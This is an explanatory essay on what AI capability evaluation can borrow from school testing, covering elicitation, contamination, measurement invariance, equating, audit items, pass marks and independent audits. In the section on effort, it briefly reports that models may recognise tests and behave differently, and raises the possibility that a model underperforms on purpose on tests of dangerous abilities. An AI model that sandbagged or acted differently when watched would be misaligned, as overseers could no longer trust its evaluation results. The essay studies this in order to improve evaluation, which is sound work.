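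Bennett argues that a summative test can support learning as a secondary purpose, as the British driving theory test does through its letter to candidates who fail. The letter does not compromise the next attempt because the questions will be different. The company can likewise publish the score first and study the failures afterwards, as long as it certifies the next version on new programs that it has kept secret until then. It can keep using the original 200 to guide improvement.

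### Measuring with help

Most tests measure what people can do alone. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought such tests missed something important. He described two children who could each solve problems on their own as well as an average eight-year-old. With leading questions and demonstrations, one could solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, but the other could solve only those meant for nine-year-olds. Vygotsky concluded that the two children were not at the same stage, because the first was ready to learn much more.

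The Israeli psychologist Reuven Feuerstein developed a practical method called dynamic assessment, in which an examiner tests a child, teaches the child how to approach the problems, and tests again. In *Handbook for Assessment in the Service of Learning, Volume III* (Tucker, Everson and colleagues, 2025), the psychologist Edmund Gordon recalls Else Haeussermann, who assessed children with neurological impairments by looking for the conditions in which each could succeed. The authorities of the time considered her approach too laborious. Other examiners give help in fixed steps, from a vague hint to a full demonstration, and record how much the child needed. Fixed steps make children's results easier to compare than improvised teaching does.

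Elicitation, like dynamic assessment, measures performance with help, but most elicitation tries to bring out what a model can already do, whereas dynamic assessment estimates what a child could soon learn. Extra training blurs this distinction, as does giving every model equal practice before a test, because either may teach a model something new as well as reveal an existing ability.

Suppose the 82 per cent in the running example came from a model that could run each program before answering. Other kinds of help might produce these scores:

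| Help given | Score | What the score shows |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no tools | 61% | How often the model repairs a program from reading it |
| One attempt, can run the program | 82% | How often it succeeds for a user who provides that tool |
| Five attempts, scoring software picks the best | 91% | How often a good repair is among the five |
| One attempt with the tool, and a hint naming the faulty line | 93% | How well it fixes faults that someone else has found |
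| One attempt with the tool, after extra training on similar faults | 96% | What a developer could get from the model with more work |

A customer should look for the row that matches how they will use the model. The 91 per cent result is of little use to someone who cannot tell which of five repairs is correct. A regulator who wants to know whether a model could ever do something dangerous needs results with strong help, since a determined user may provide that help. A failure without tools is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, just as the eight-year-old level was weak evidence of what Vygotsky's first child could do with help.

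A report should therefore list, alongside the score, the help the model received, including the prompt, tools, computing budget, number of attempts, hints, extra training and the method evaluators used to choose among several answers. Without these details, a company that reports 91 per cent may seem to have a better model than one that reports 82 per cent, even if both tested the same model.

Evaluators should also say how they found the best form of help. If they tried forty prompts on the 200 programs and kept the one with the highest score, they reused the test, just as a developer does by keeping only the training changes that happened to raise the score. They can avoid this by using other programs to choose the prompt, then running it once on the 200.

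## Where does the comparison between students and AI models fail?

A bar examination leaves out most of what lawyers do, but it is still useful because people's abilities go together in familiar ways. Someone who knows enough law to pass can normally also tell a real court case from one they have made up, so examiners hardly need to test for this. A language model might pass and still invent cases. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) mentions three lawyers whom an American judge sanctioned for citing fake cases that an AI had generated.

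Sühr and colleagues make the strongest case against borrowing from education. Test designers choose questions and interpret scores by studying how a particular human population answers, such as English-speaking adults. A model can still get a score even though it does not belong to that population. Sühr and colleagues compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

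The objection also applies to the running example. A firm might hire programmers after watching them repair ten short functions, because people who can do this can usually also make sense of a customer's vague complaint. The firm cannot assume the same of a model, so it would have to test both skills.

### Do the same abilities go together?

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. In one task, the test-taker repeats a list of digits, and in another decides whether a letter matches the one two or three places earlier. Psychologists use both to study working memory. They use a third task, naming a colour while ignoring a word for a different colour, to study self-control. The table shows how scores on these tasks correlate.

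| Pair of tasks | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Digits and letters | .32 | .08 |
| Digits and colours | .06 | .44 |

How well a person repeats digits slightly helps to predict that person's score on the letters. A model's digit score is almost no help in predicting its letter score, but it predicts the colour score fairly well. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two human figures come from different groups of people, and when Hou and colleagues compared how a larger set of tasks grouped together, the difference between people and models was not statistically reliable.

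On ordinary benchmarks, abilities seem to correlate more strongly in models than in people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 90 per cent of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, compared with the 40 to 60 per cent that researchers usually attribute to general intelligence in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. A short test might therefore reveal more about a model than about a person. But these samples mix weak and strong models, so Kearns's warning about size applies here too.

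### Measurement invariance

An item is measurement invariant if test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of each possible score, whichever group they belong to:

P(X = x | θ, group) = P(X = x | θ)

X is the score on the item, and θ is ability. Models can outscore people on average without breaking this rule, as long as a model and a person of equal ability would do equally well on each item.

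The comparison between students and AI models fails on digit recall tasks. People repeated nine digits in the right order 33 per cent of the time, and AI models did so 75 per cent of the time. People repeated three digits backwards 96 per cent of the time and AI models 61 per cent, so the easier task for people was the harder one for AI models. In the simplest item response model, items differ only in difficulty, so an item that is easier for one group is easier for every group, and a difference in ability could not produce this reversal.

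The likely reason is that the digits stayed in the model's prompt. Repeating nine digits tests the memory of a person who has just heard them, but a model can copy them from its prompt. Hou and colleagues did not give people the text version, so they cannot separate the effect of the new format from other differences between people and models. The gap between forward and backward lists was also smaller in the nine largest models they compared, and they did not test any closed models.

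*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,547 children aged five to twelve with models that can process pictures and found a similar reversal. In mathematics, the children had most trouble with multiplication and fractions, while the models had most trouble counting objects in a picture. The more capable models' difficulties matched the children's somewhat more closely, so the mismatch may shrink as models improve, but it has not disappeared. In *The Shared Word* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 per cent of the 43 Dutch word puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong.

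Many school tests adapt to the pupil and skip the easy questions once the pupil has answered harder ones. Skipping them may not be safe with a model. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), five French speakers did gradually worse as questions went from beginner to expert level. Models stayed close to guessing at every level, including the easiest, on topics unfamiliar to them.

Sühr and colleagues use a personality questionnaire to illustrate the problem. One item, about being inventive, is meant to measure open-mindedness. Among 470 people, the item's loading on that trait was 0.60, so the trait explained 36 per cent (0.60²) of the variation in their answers. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, and the trait explained only 6 per cent.

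This comparison is weaker than it looks because the human figure reflects differences between 470 people, while GPT-4's reflects differences between 100 runs of one model. The differences between runs may be mostly chance. Similarly, asking one person the same question 100 times would not show how that person compares with others. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable.

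A comparison of many models avoids this difficulty. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. People who agree with a statement such as "I am talkative" tend to disagree with its opposite, and among people the correlations between the two kinds of item ranged from −.69 to −.82. Among the models, they ranged from +.61 to +.81. Models that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too, so their scores mostly measured a tendency to agree.

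Invariance can also fail between two models. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, as Sühr and colleagues point out, so a developer can raise a model's average more by training it on law than on chemistry. The higher average would not mean that the training in law had increased the model's general intelligence.

### Copies, versions and populations

Other differences between models and pupils make testing easier in some ways and harder in others. Evaluators can rerun a copy of a model that remembers nothing of the last attempt, so they can change one detail at a time. In the running example, they could change only the variable names in a faulty program and compare the model's repairs of the two versions. This gives AI evaluators a better way to find the cause of a failure than education researchers have.

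A model's mistakes also do more harm because many copies of it are in use. Thirty pupils in a class will have different misconceptions, but if a model tends to start its function from −1000, it may do so for every customer. A weakness that affects one program in 500 matters more when one model repairs millions of programs.

A model may also have read most published tests. This contamination is a particular problem with tests designed for people, because the well-known ones have circulated for years. Hou and colleagues took their materials from published studies and did not check whether the models had already seen them.

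A pupil's mark depends on the time allowed and whether calculators are permitted, but an examination board can fix these conditions once for everybody. A model has no natural computing budget, set of tools or prompt. One small model in Tan and colleagues' study scored from 28 to 57 per cent on the children's mathematics questions, depending on the prompt. A single score is therefore less informative for a model than for a pupil. However, evaluators can test the same model under many conditions, whereas that much testing would exhaust a child.

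Pupils and models both change between tests. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) calls this a shared challenge, but a pupil changes gradually, whereas a company can replace the model behind a product overnight without telling its users. A test result may then describe a model that nobody can use any more. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, therefore recommends that researchers track fixed versions over time. Evaluators who hold a model's parameters can retest an identical copy ten years later, which is impossible with a pupil.

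The hardest difference to work around is that models do not come from a natural population. A percentile on a school test depends on a sample of other pupils. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but developers made many of them by modifying the same few originals. If someone uploaded a thousand slightly different copies of a weak model, every stronger model's percentile would rise. Small samples are also a problem. Federiakin notes that a firm with a single custom model can track its progress on a benchmark but cannot fit a psychometric model, which needs many test-takers. Evaluators can instead judge models against a fixed standard, as a driving test does, but then they have to justify the standard.

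### Effort and the recognition of tests

Students do not always try their best. *Measuring Success in Education* (Gneezy, List and colleagues, 2019) studied this at two American and four Shanghai high schools. Students had 25 minutes to answer 25 mathematics questions from PISA, an international test of fifteen-year-olds. The researchers gave some of the American students an envelope containing $25 and took back $1 for each wrong or blank answer. Students in Shanghai got a similar offer in their own currency. Students learned about the money just before the test, so it could not have affected how much they studied.

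The money made no significant difference in Shanghai, but it raised American scores by about 1.4 questions, or 0.2 standard deviations. According to the 2017 version of the paper, many unpaid American students stopped answering in the second half of the test, and payment raised the share of questions attempted there by about 10 percentage points. Paid students also got more of their attempted questions right, so they were not just guessing. The weakest students attempted more questions, but their scores hardly rose. Gneezy and colleagues estimate that the same effect on the real 2012 PISA would have moved the United States from 36th to about 19th in mathematics. Two schools cannot represent a country, so that ranking is only an illustration. The experiment does show that a low score on a test that does not count can reflect a lack of effort as well as a lack of knowledge.

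Models do not get bored halfway through a test. If each question comes in a new conversation, the model cannot tell how many are left. The closest equivalent to effort is the computing budget, which evaluators can set. Differences in effort therefore distort audit test results less for models than for pupils.

However, models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a study of this by Salecha and colleagues, in which models described themselves more favourably, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as they answered more items of a personality questionnaire. The effect was larger in more capable models. The study measured self-descriptions rather than ability, but a model might also perform below its ability on a capability test. Paying the American students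 brought their scores closer to what they could do. Evaluators cannot rely on such an incentive with a model, so a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is less reassuring than it seems.

### Fairness and welfare

Much of educational assessment exists to protect test takers. A pupil can lose a university place because of a bad score, so test makers look for questions that put one group at a disadvantage. They compare pupils from two groups who have the same overall ability, and flag any question that one group gets right more often. Researchers call this differential item functioning (DIF). It is a failure of measurement invariance in a single question, but not always a sign of unfairness. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) examined 42,180 questions from American state tests and found that many of the words linked to DIF belonged to minor topics the tests were meant to cover.

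Schools also have to consider how a test affects the child who takes it. Tan and colleagues used tests that select questions to suit each child, partly to prevent boredom and frustration, but the models had to answer every question at least ten times.

Concerns about fairness to students have no direct counterpart in capability testing, because a model can't lose a university place. Evaluators can set impossible tasks, test for days and never reveal the results. They can also drop rules that schools adopted for fairness, such as the same time limit for everybody, when they would learn more by varying the conditions. But a bad AI test can still be unfair to the people who rely on its result. If a company tests its model only in English, for example, the score may mislead customers who write in Swahili.

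### Do the methods transfer?

Evaluators can drop human tests and norms and still use the methods that education researchers use to check them. Sühr and colleagues, for example, used factor analysis to argue that the questionnaire fails for GPT-4, and they suggest the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* as a blueprint for AI. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems* (2025) similarly uses a social science framework that separates a broad concept, its precise definition, the instrument and the resulting measurements.

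Some of these methods already work well. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab reports that item response models fit benchmark results well because the data have the same form as students' test results, with right or wrong answers to questions of varying difficulty, and not because AI resembles people. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) checked translated benchmarks for differential item functioning and found differences that an average score would have hidden. Compared with the English versions, 48 per cent of the items in a set of school mathematics problems and 32 per cent of those in MMLU were significantly easier or harder than they should have been. For Swahili, the figures were 63 and 69 per cent.

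Other methods transfer less well. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality, argues that models do not meet the assumptions of factor analysis. Failing a strict check of invariance (whether a test measures the same thing in different groups) is not conclusive. *GYROval* notes that one widely used index of human values fails this check across countries, and that some researchers consider the requirement too strict even for people.

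The methods that transfer best compare a score with other evidence, such as an audit test, a second marking or a record of repairs at work. They do not depend on which abilities tend to occur together in a test-taker. Methods that infer a hidden ability from correlations need a large sample of comparable test-takers, which is rarely available for AI models. A company that claims only that its model can repair small programs can rely mostly on the first kind of method. If it infers from those repairs that the model would make a good programmer, it is relying on a pattern observed in people, and it needs new evidence that models follow the same pattern.

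## Which safeguards from school testing could AI evaluators adopt?

Examination boards write new papers every year, partly because pupils and teachers have seen the old ones. AI benchmarks can need replacing even if nobody has seen the questions. FrontierMath is a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. The QbitAI journalist henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, reports that the best score was about 5 per cent at the launch in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 per cent (40 of the 41 unpublished problems). It had solved the only problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

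Much of that rise was probably real progress, given what AI has since done in mathematics. But a better model than Astra could solve at most one more problem, so Tier 4 can no longer measure how much better it is.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026, so no model trained before then could have learned the solutions. Models have to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Astra solved two in a run that cost roughly $20,000, and four other models solved none. As solutions appear, Epoch plans to drop the problems solved before a model's training ended and compare models on the rest.

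### Secret and rotating item banks

An examination board can keep a bank of many more questions than one paper needs, draw a different set for each sitting, and withdraw any question that becomes known. This stops candidates from memorising answers, but not from practising the type of question. FrontierMath works partly this way. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), 12 of the benchmark's 338 problems are public, and reported scores normally come from the others.

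Test questions are harder to keep secret in AI evaluation than in schools. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, point out that evaluators often send their questions to the developer's servers, where the developer may store them and train later models on them. Evaluators should therefore treat a question as exposed once they have used it, unless they ran the model on their own machines or trust the developer to delete the question. Some benchmark builders also put a unique marker, called a canary string, in their files. Developers can use it to filter those files out of training data, but this doesn't work if someone has copied the questions without the marker.

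The main drawback is the work of writing replacement questions. Writers of Tier 4 problems typically spent several weeks on research that they condensed into one question. Constantly replacing questions also makes it hard to tell whether this year's higher score means a better model or an easier test.

### Different forms on one scale

In matrix sampling, each test-taker sees only part of a large pool of questions. Schools use it to cover a whole curriculum without testing any child for days, and then report results for groups of pupils. AI evaluators can use it to save money and limit how much of the pool a developer sees. If they divide 2,000 faulty programs into ten sets of 200 and use a different set for each release, a developer that keeps every program it receives will have seen only half the pool after five releases. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, uses the method to save time for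 its professional forecasters, who answer only a third of the questions it gives to AI systems.

Comparisons become less precise when models answer different questions, because one set may be easier. With the variances assumed earlier for the running example, two models must differ by 5.9 percentage points to be distinguishable if they attempt the same 200 programs, and by 7.8 points if each attempts a different 200.

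Examination boards correct for differences in difficulty between versions of a test by equating, often using questions that appear in both versions. AI evaluators could do the same. Suppose last year's model repaired 75 per cent of the programs in the old test, and the same share of the 40 programs that the new test repeats. This year's model repairs 80 per cent of those 40, but only 70 per cent of the new programs. Because it did 5 points better on the shared programs, evaluators would expect it to repair about 80 per cent of any programs as hard as the old ones. They would conclude that the new programs are about 10 points harder and report a score of 80 per cent on the old scale.

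Suppose that the 40 shared programs had leaked, and that without the leak the new model would have repaired only 70 per cent of them. The new programs are then no harder, and the model is 5 points worse than its predecessor, but equating has made it look better. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) describes the same problem in schools, where coaching on the shared questions can push the whole scale upwards by an unknown amount.

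One remedy they discuss is to have pupils who are not subject to the high-stakes test answer both sets of questions. But their schools have little reason to agree, and the pupils may not try hard. AI evaluators can do this much more easily by keeping several older models unchanged and running them on both sets. If the older models' training ended before anyone wrote either set, they cannot have learned the answers. The method still works only if programs that are harder for old models are also harder for new ones, by about the same amount.

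The Epoch Capabilities Index is a looser AI counterpart that puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but that Fable leads 167 to 164 on software engineering. The overall score would therefore mislead a firm choosing a model to repair programs.

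### Audit items inside the test

Koretz and Béguin propose putting audit items inside the main test, because a separate audit test may not exist for the right age group and pupils may not try hard on it. Some items would cover content the test usually omits, and others would cover familiar content in an unfamiliar style. For example, questions about Pythagoras' theorem usually have whole-number answers, so one American test-preparation book told pupils to remember the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A suitable audit item would allow a calculator and have an answer that is not a whole number. If pupils do well on the usual questions and badly on the audit items, coaching may be the reason.

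Test makers who include audit items from the first year get an uninflated baseline, but they don't yet know which patterns teachers will exploit. If they wait to see the patterns, they lose that baseline. Koretz and Béguin suggest including some audit items from the start and adding others later, if there is room.

Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, tested audit items in New York State. Over three years, eighth-grade mathematics scores there had risen nearly seven times as much on the state test as on the National Assessment. In one of three studies, the state let the researchers add up to four audit items to each form. They could not measure inflation by subtracting pupils' scores on the audit items from their scores on the regular items, because the audit items might have been harder for everyone. They therefore examined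 which pupils had the largest gaps between the two scores. In many of the trials, the gap was related to having scored just below the proficiency mark the year before. Teachers had the most to gain from coaching these pupils. Other trials found no such relationship, perhaps because there were so few audit items.

FrontierMath has something close to an audit set. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and to 28 of the 48 then in Tier 4. Epoch withheld the rest.

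| GPT-5.4 Pro | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. With 53 withheld solutions in Tiers 1–3, a gap would have to be about 15 points to reach significance, so these results can't rule out moderate inflation. The two groups of problems may also differ in difficulty, and running older models on both would help show whether they do.

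### Questions whose answers do not exist yet

Nobody can leak the answer to a question about next month's events. Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems give probabilities for such events, and it scores them once the outcome is known. One question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Metaculus hid professional forecasters' predictions from the AI systems to prevent copying.

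In spring 2026, a team of ten bots trailed a team of ten professionals by 1.25 points per question on 99 shared questions, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20.03 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points in summer 2026, which could easily be due to chance. Including the professionals makes seasons easier to compare, because both teams answer the same questions within each season. The comparison would be less reliable if the professionals improved or Metaculus replaced them.

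Forecasting tests take weeks or months to produce results, and they can be expensive to run. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) offers $175,000 a year in prizes. A system can also still copy a good forecast if someone else has made one. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* says leading systems probably match elite human forecasters on ForecastBench, a rival test. But for its market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore do well by repeating that price.

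The idea can still help evaluators test program repair. They can collect faults that programmers report after a model's training ends, and test the model on them before anyone publishes a fix.

### Setting a pass mark

A score of 82 per cent doesn't tell a firm whether a model is good enough. Schools and licensing bodies often set a pass mark by the Angoff method. Experts imagine a candidate who is only just competent, and estimate the probability that this person would answer each question correctly. The average of their totals is the pass mark. Here, three programmers rate five faulty programs:

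| Program | First expert | Second expert | Third expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Total | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.40 |

The pass mark is 3.4 out of 5, or 68 per cent. The method prevents a developer from choosing a pass mark after seeing its own score. It also sets a lower mark when the questions are harder. However, it takes experts' time, and another panel might choose a different mark.

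Experts can picture a barely competent programmer because they have worked with some, but they can't picture a barely competent model, which may fail on programs that any programmer would repair. The panel should therefore keep picturing a human candidate and set separate limits on errors that matter more in a model, such as damaging correct programs. AI evaluators more often compare models with people directly, as Metaculus does. That comparison shows which is better, but not whether either is good enough for a particular job.

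### Weighting items when developers respond

Most benchmarks give every item equal weight, so developers can raise their average fastest by working on whatever is cheapest to improve. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model this as a principal–agent problem, in which one party sets the rewards and another decides where to put its effort. The benchmark's designer publishes the weights, and the developer responds. For a single item, the best weight is

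v = xw / (x + rs)

Here w is the social value of a gain on the item, x is how readily effort improves it, s is how much results vary by chance, and r is how strongly the developer dislikes risk. If w is 1, x is 4 and rs is 1, the weight is 0.8. If w is still 1 but x is 1 and rs is 4, the weight is 0.2, because the item is noisy and effort hardly improves it.

Haupt and colleagues estimated these quantities for individual items from a collection that includes MMLU and HellaSwag. Fine-tuning on examples was the cheapest way to improve about half of the items, reinforcement learning was cheapest for about a third, and pretraining was cheapest for 14 per cent. Weighting items equally may therefore draw developers away from improvements that require pretraining. They estimated social value from surveys of which tasks workers want AI to help with or take over. By that measure, every mathematics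 item was inferior to at least one general-knowledge item. Someone who cares more about scientific discovery would assign different values, which might reverse that result.

The estimates come from small models, and Haupt and colleagues do not calculate a final set of weights. The formula also treats a higher item score as a real benefit, so an item that developers can easily coach a model on will look easy to improve and get more weight unless the designer lowers its value. For now, evaluators could apply the general lesson by weighting kinds of fault by how often they occur and how much harm they do, instead of by how many examples someone happened to collect.

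### Manuals and independent examiners

The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* state that a test's publisher should document the test's intended uses, how it was developed and scored, the conditions for taking it, and the evidence for its validity and reliability. This documentation lets readers see what a score covers. Writing it takes little work compared with building the test, although gathering the evidence may take much more.

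Unlike a school test manual, an AI manual needs to state how much of the test was in the model's training data. Only the developer can measure this directly. Zhang and colleagues examined 30 models with results published before September 2024 and found adequate public information for nine, of which four had open training data and five had published overlap figures and a method. They argue that every developer reporting results on a public test should release its training data or publish overlap figures and its method, much as statisticians report confidence intervals. They cite GPT-4, which solved ten out of ten older programming problems but none of a newer set. An overlap figure doesn't prove that a test is fair, since a search may miss paraphrases, and Zhang and colleagues did not judge the quality of each developer's method.

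Evaluators need to be equally open about test conditions. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the foundation recorded 62.7 per cent for Astra in its standard setup and 99.9 per cent in one using a "Provider Adapter". OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlighted the 99.9 per cent score. Both scores may be accurate, but a customer needs to know which setup is closer to their own.

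The same reasoning supports having someone other than the developer run the test. An examiner who gains nothing from a high score has less reason to choose flattering conditions or leave out bad results. But the examiner still needs money and access to the model, and can become dependent on the developer for both. Epoch discloses that OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, which lets readers take the connection into account but doesn't remove it.

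Illinois will require a broader outside check, an annual independent audit of large frontier developers, from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). To check a capability claim, an auditor will need the developer to supply the exact claim, the model version tested, the full test conditions, and a record of every attempt, including unpublished ones. The auditor will also need to see the secret questions and run some new ones. Otherwise the audit can confirm only that the developer followed its own procedure.

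### What secrecy hides

FrontierMath also shows the main drawback of secrecy. Epoch AI had mathematicians re-review a random sample of the problems, and they found errors in about 1 in 20. OpenAI later noticed more errors than expected in its own testing, and Epoch then used AI models to look for mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch warned in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June, together 42 per cent of the set.

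Most outside mathematicians could not have found these errors because they could not see the problems, although a developer with access could have. Publishing everything at the start might have exposed the errors sooner, but it would also have put the problems into training data.

Secrecy is only useful while a question still counts towards scores. Evaluators can keep questions secret until then, let a trusted outsider inspect them, and publish them with the models' answers once they are retired. Critics can then find mistakes, and the evaluators can correct old results. This requires a steady supply of new questions, and short faulty programs are much easier to produce than research mathematics problems.

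### A test for the program-repair claim

The claim should be narrow enough to test. In the running example, it could be that the model can repair a common kind of fault in one attempt when given a Python or Java program of up to fifty lines, a description of the program's purpose and the means to run it. The claim assumes that a programmer will review the repair. It does not cover larger systems or unsupervised changes.

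An independent body would build the task pool from records of real faults, representing each kind according to how often it occurs. Every six months, it would write a fresh audit set of 200 faulty programs and 50 sound ones, varying their style and content. It would use the previous round's fresh set alongside the new one as the familiar set, then publish that older set. Each program would therefore count in two rounds. If a program takes two hours to write and check, each round would need 500 hours of work.

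The body would run the company's model on all 500 programs, along with five older models kept on its own machines to check whether one set is harder. Suppose the scores on faulty programs match the earlier example of inflation. The company's model scores 82 per cent on the familiar set and 73 on the fresh set, while the older models average 60 and 58. The company's model drops 9 points and the older models drop 2, so the estimated inflation is again 7 points. With the variances assumed earlier, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so there is probably some inflation, but its size is very uncertain. The main score would be the 73 per cent from the fresh set, with a margin of 5.5 points either way.

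Software would mark the repairs using inputs that the model never sees. Two programmers who do not know which model wrote a repair would then review a random sample of the repairs that passed, and the body would report how many the programmers would accept. Before anyone saw the results, a panel would set the pass mark for the software's score. If the panel again chose 68 per cent, the model's score would be above the pass mark, but the margin of error would extend down to 67.5 per cent, so the body should report that the model has not yet clearly met the standard.

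The public report would give the claim, the exact model version, its tools and computing budget, and both scores with their margins of error. It would also list results for each kind of fault, the share of sound programs that the model damaged, the developer's overlap figures, and who paid for the test. The developer would get no other details until the programs were retired.

The result would expire after twelve months, or as soon as the company changed the model. The body would also replace the test early if any model scored above 95 per cent on the fresh set, because a score that high would leave too little room to measure improvement.
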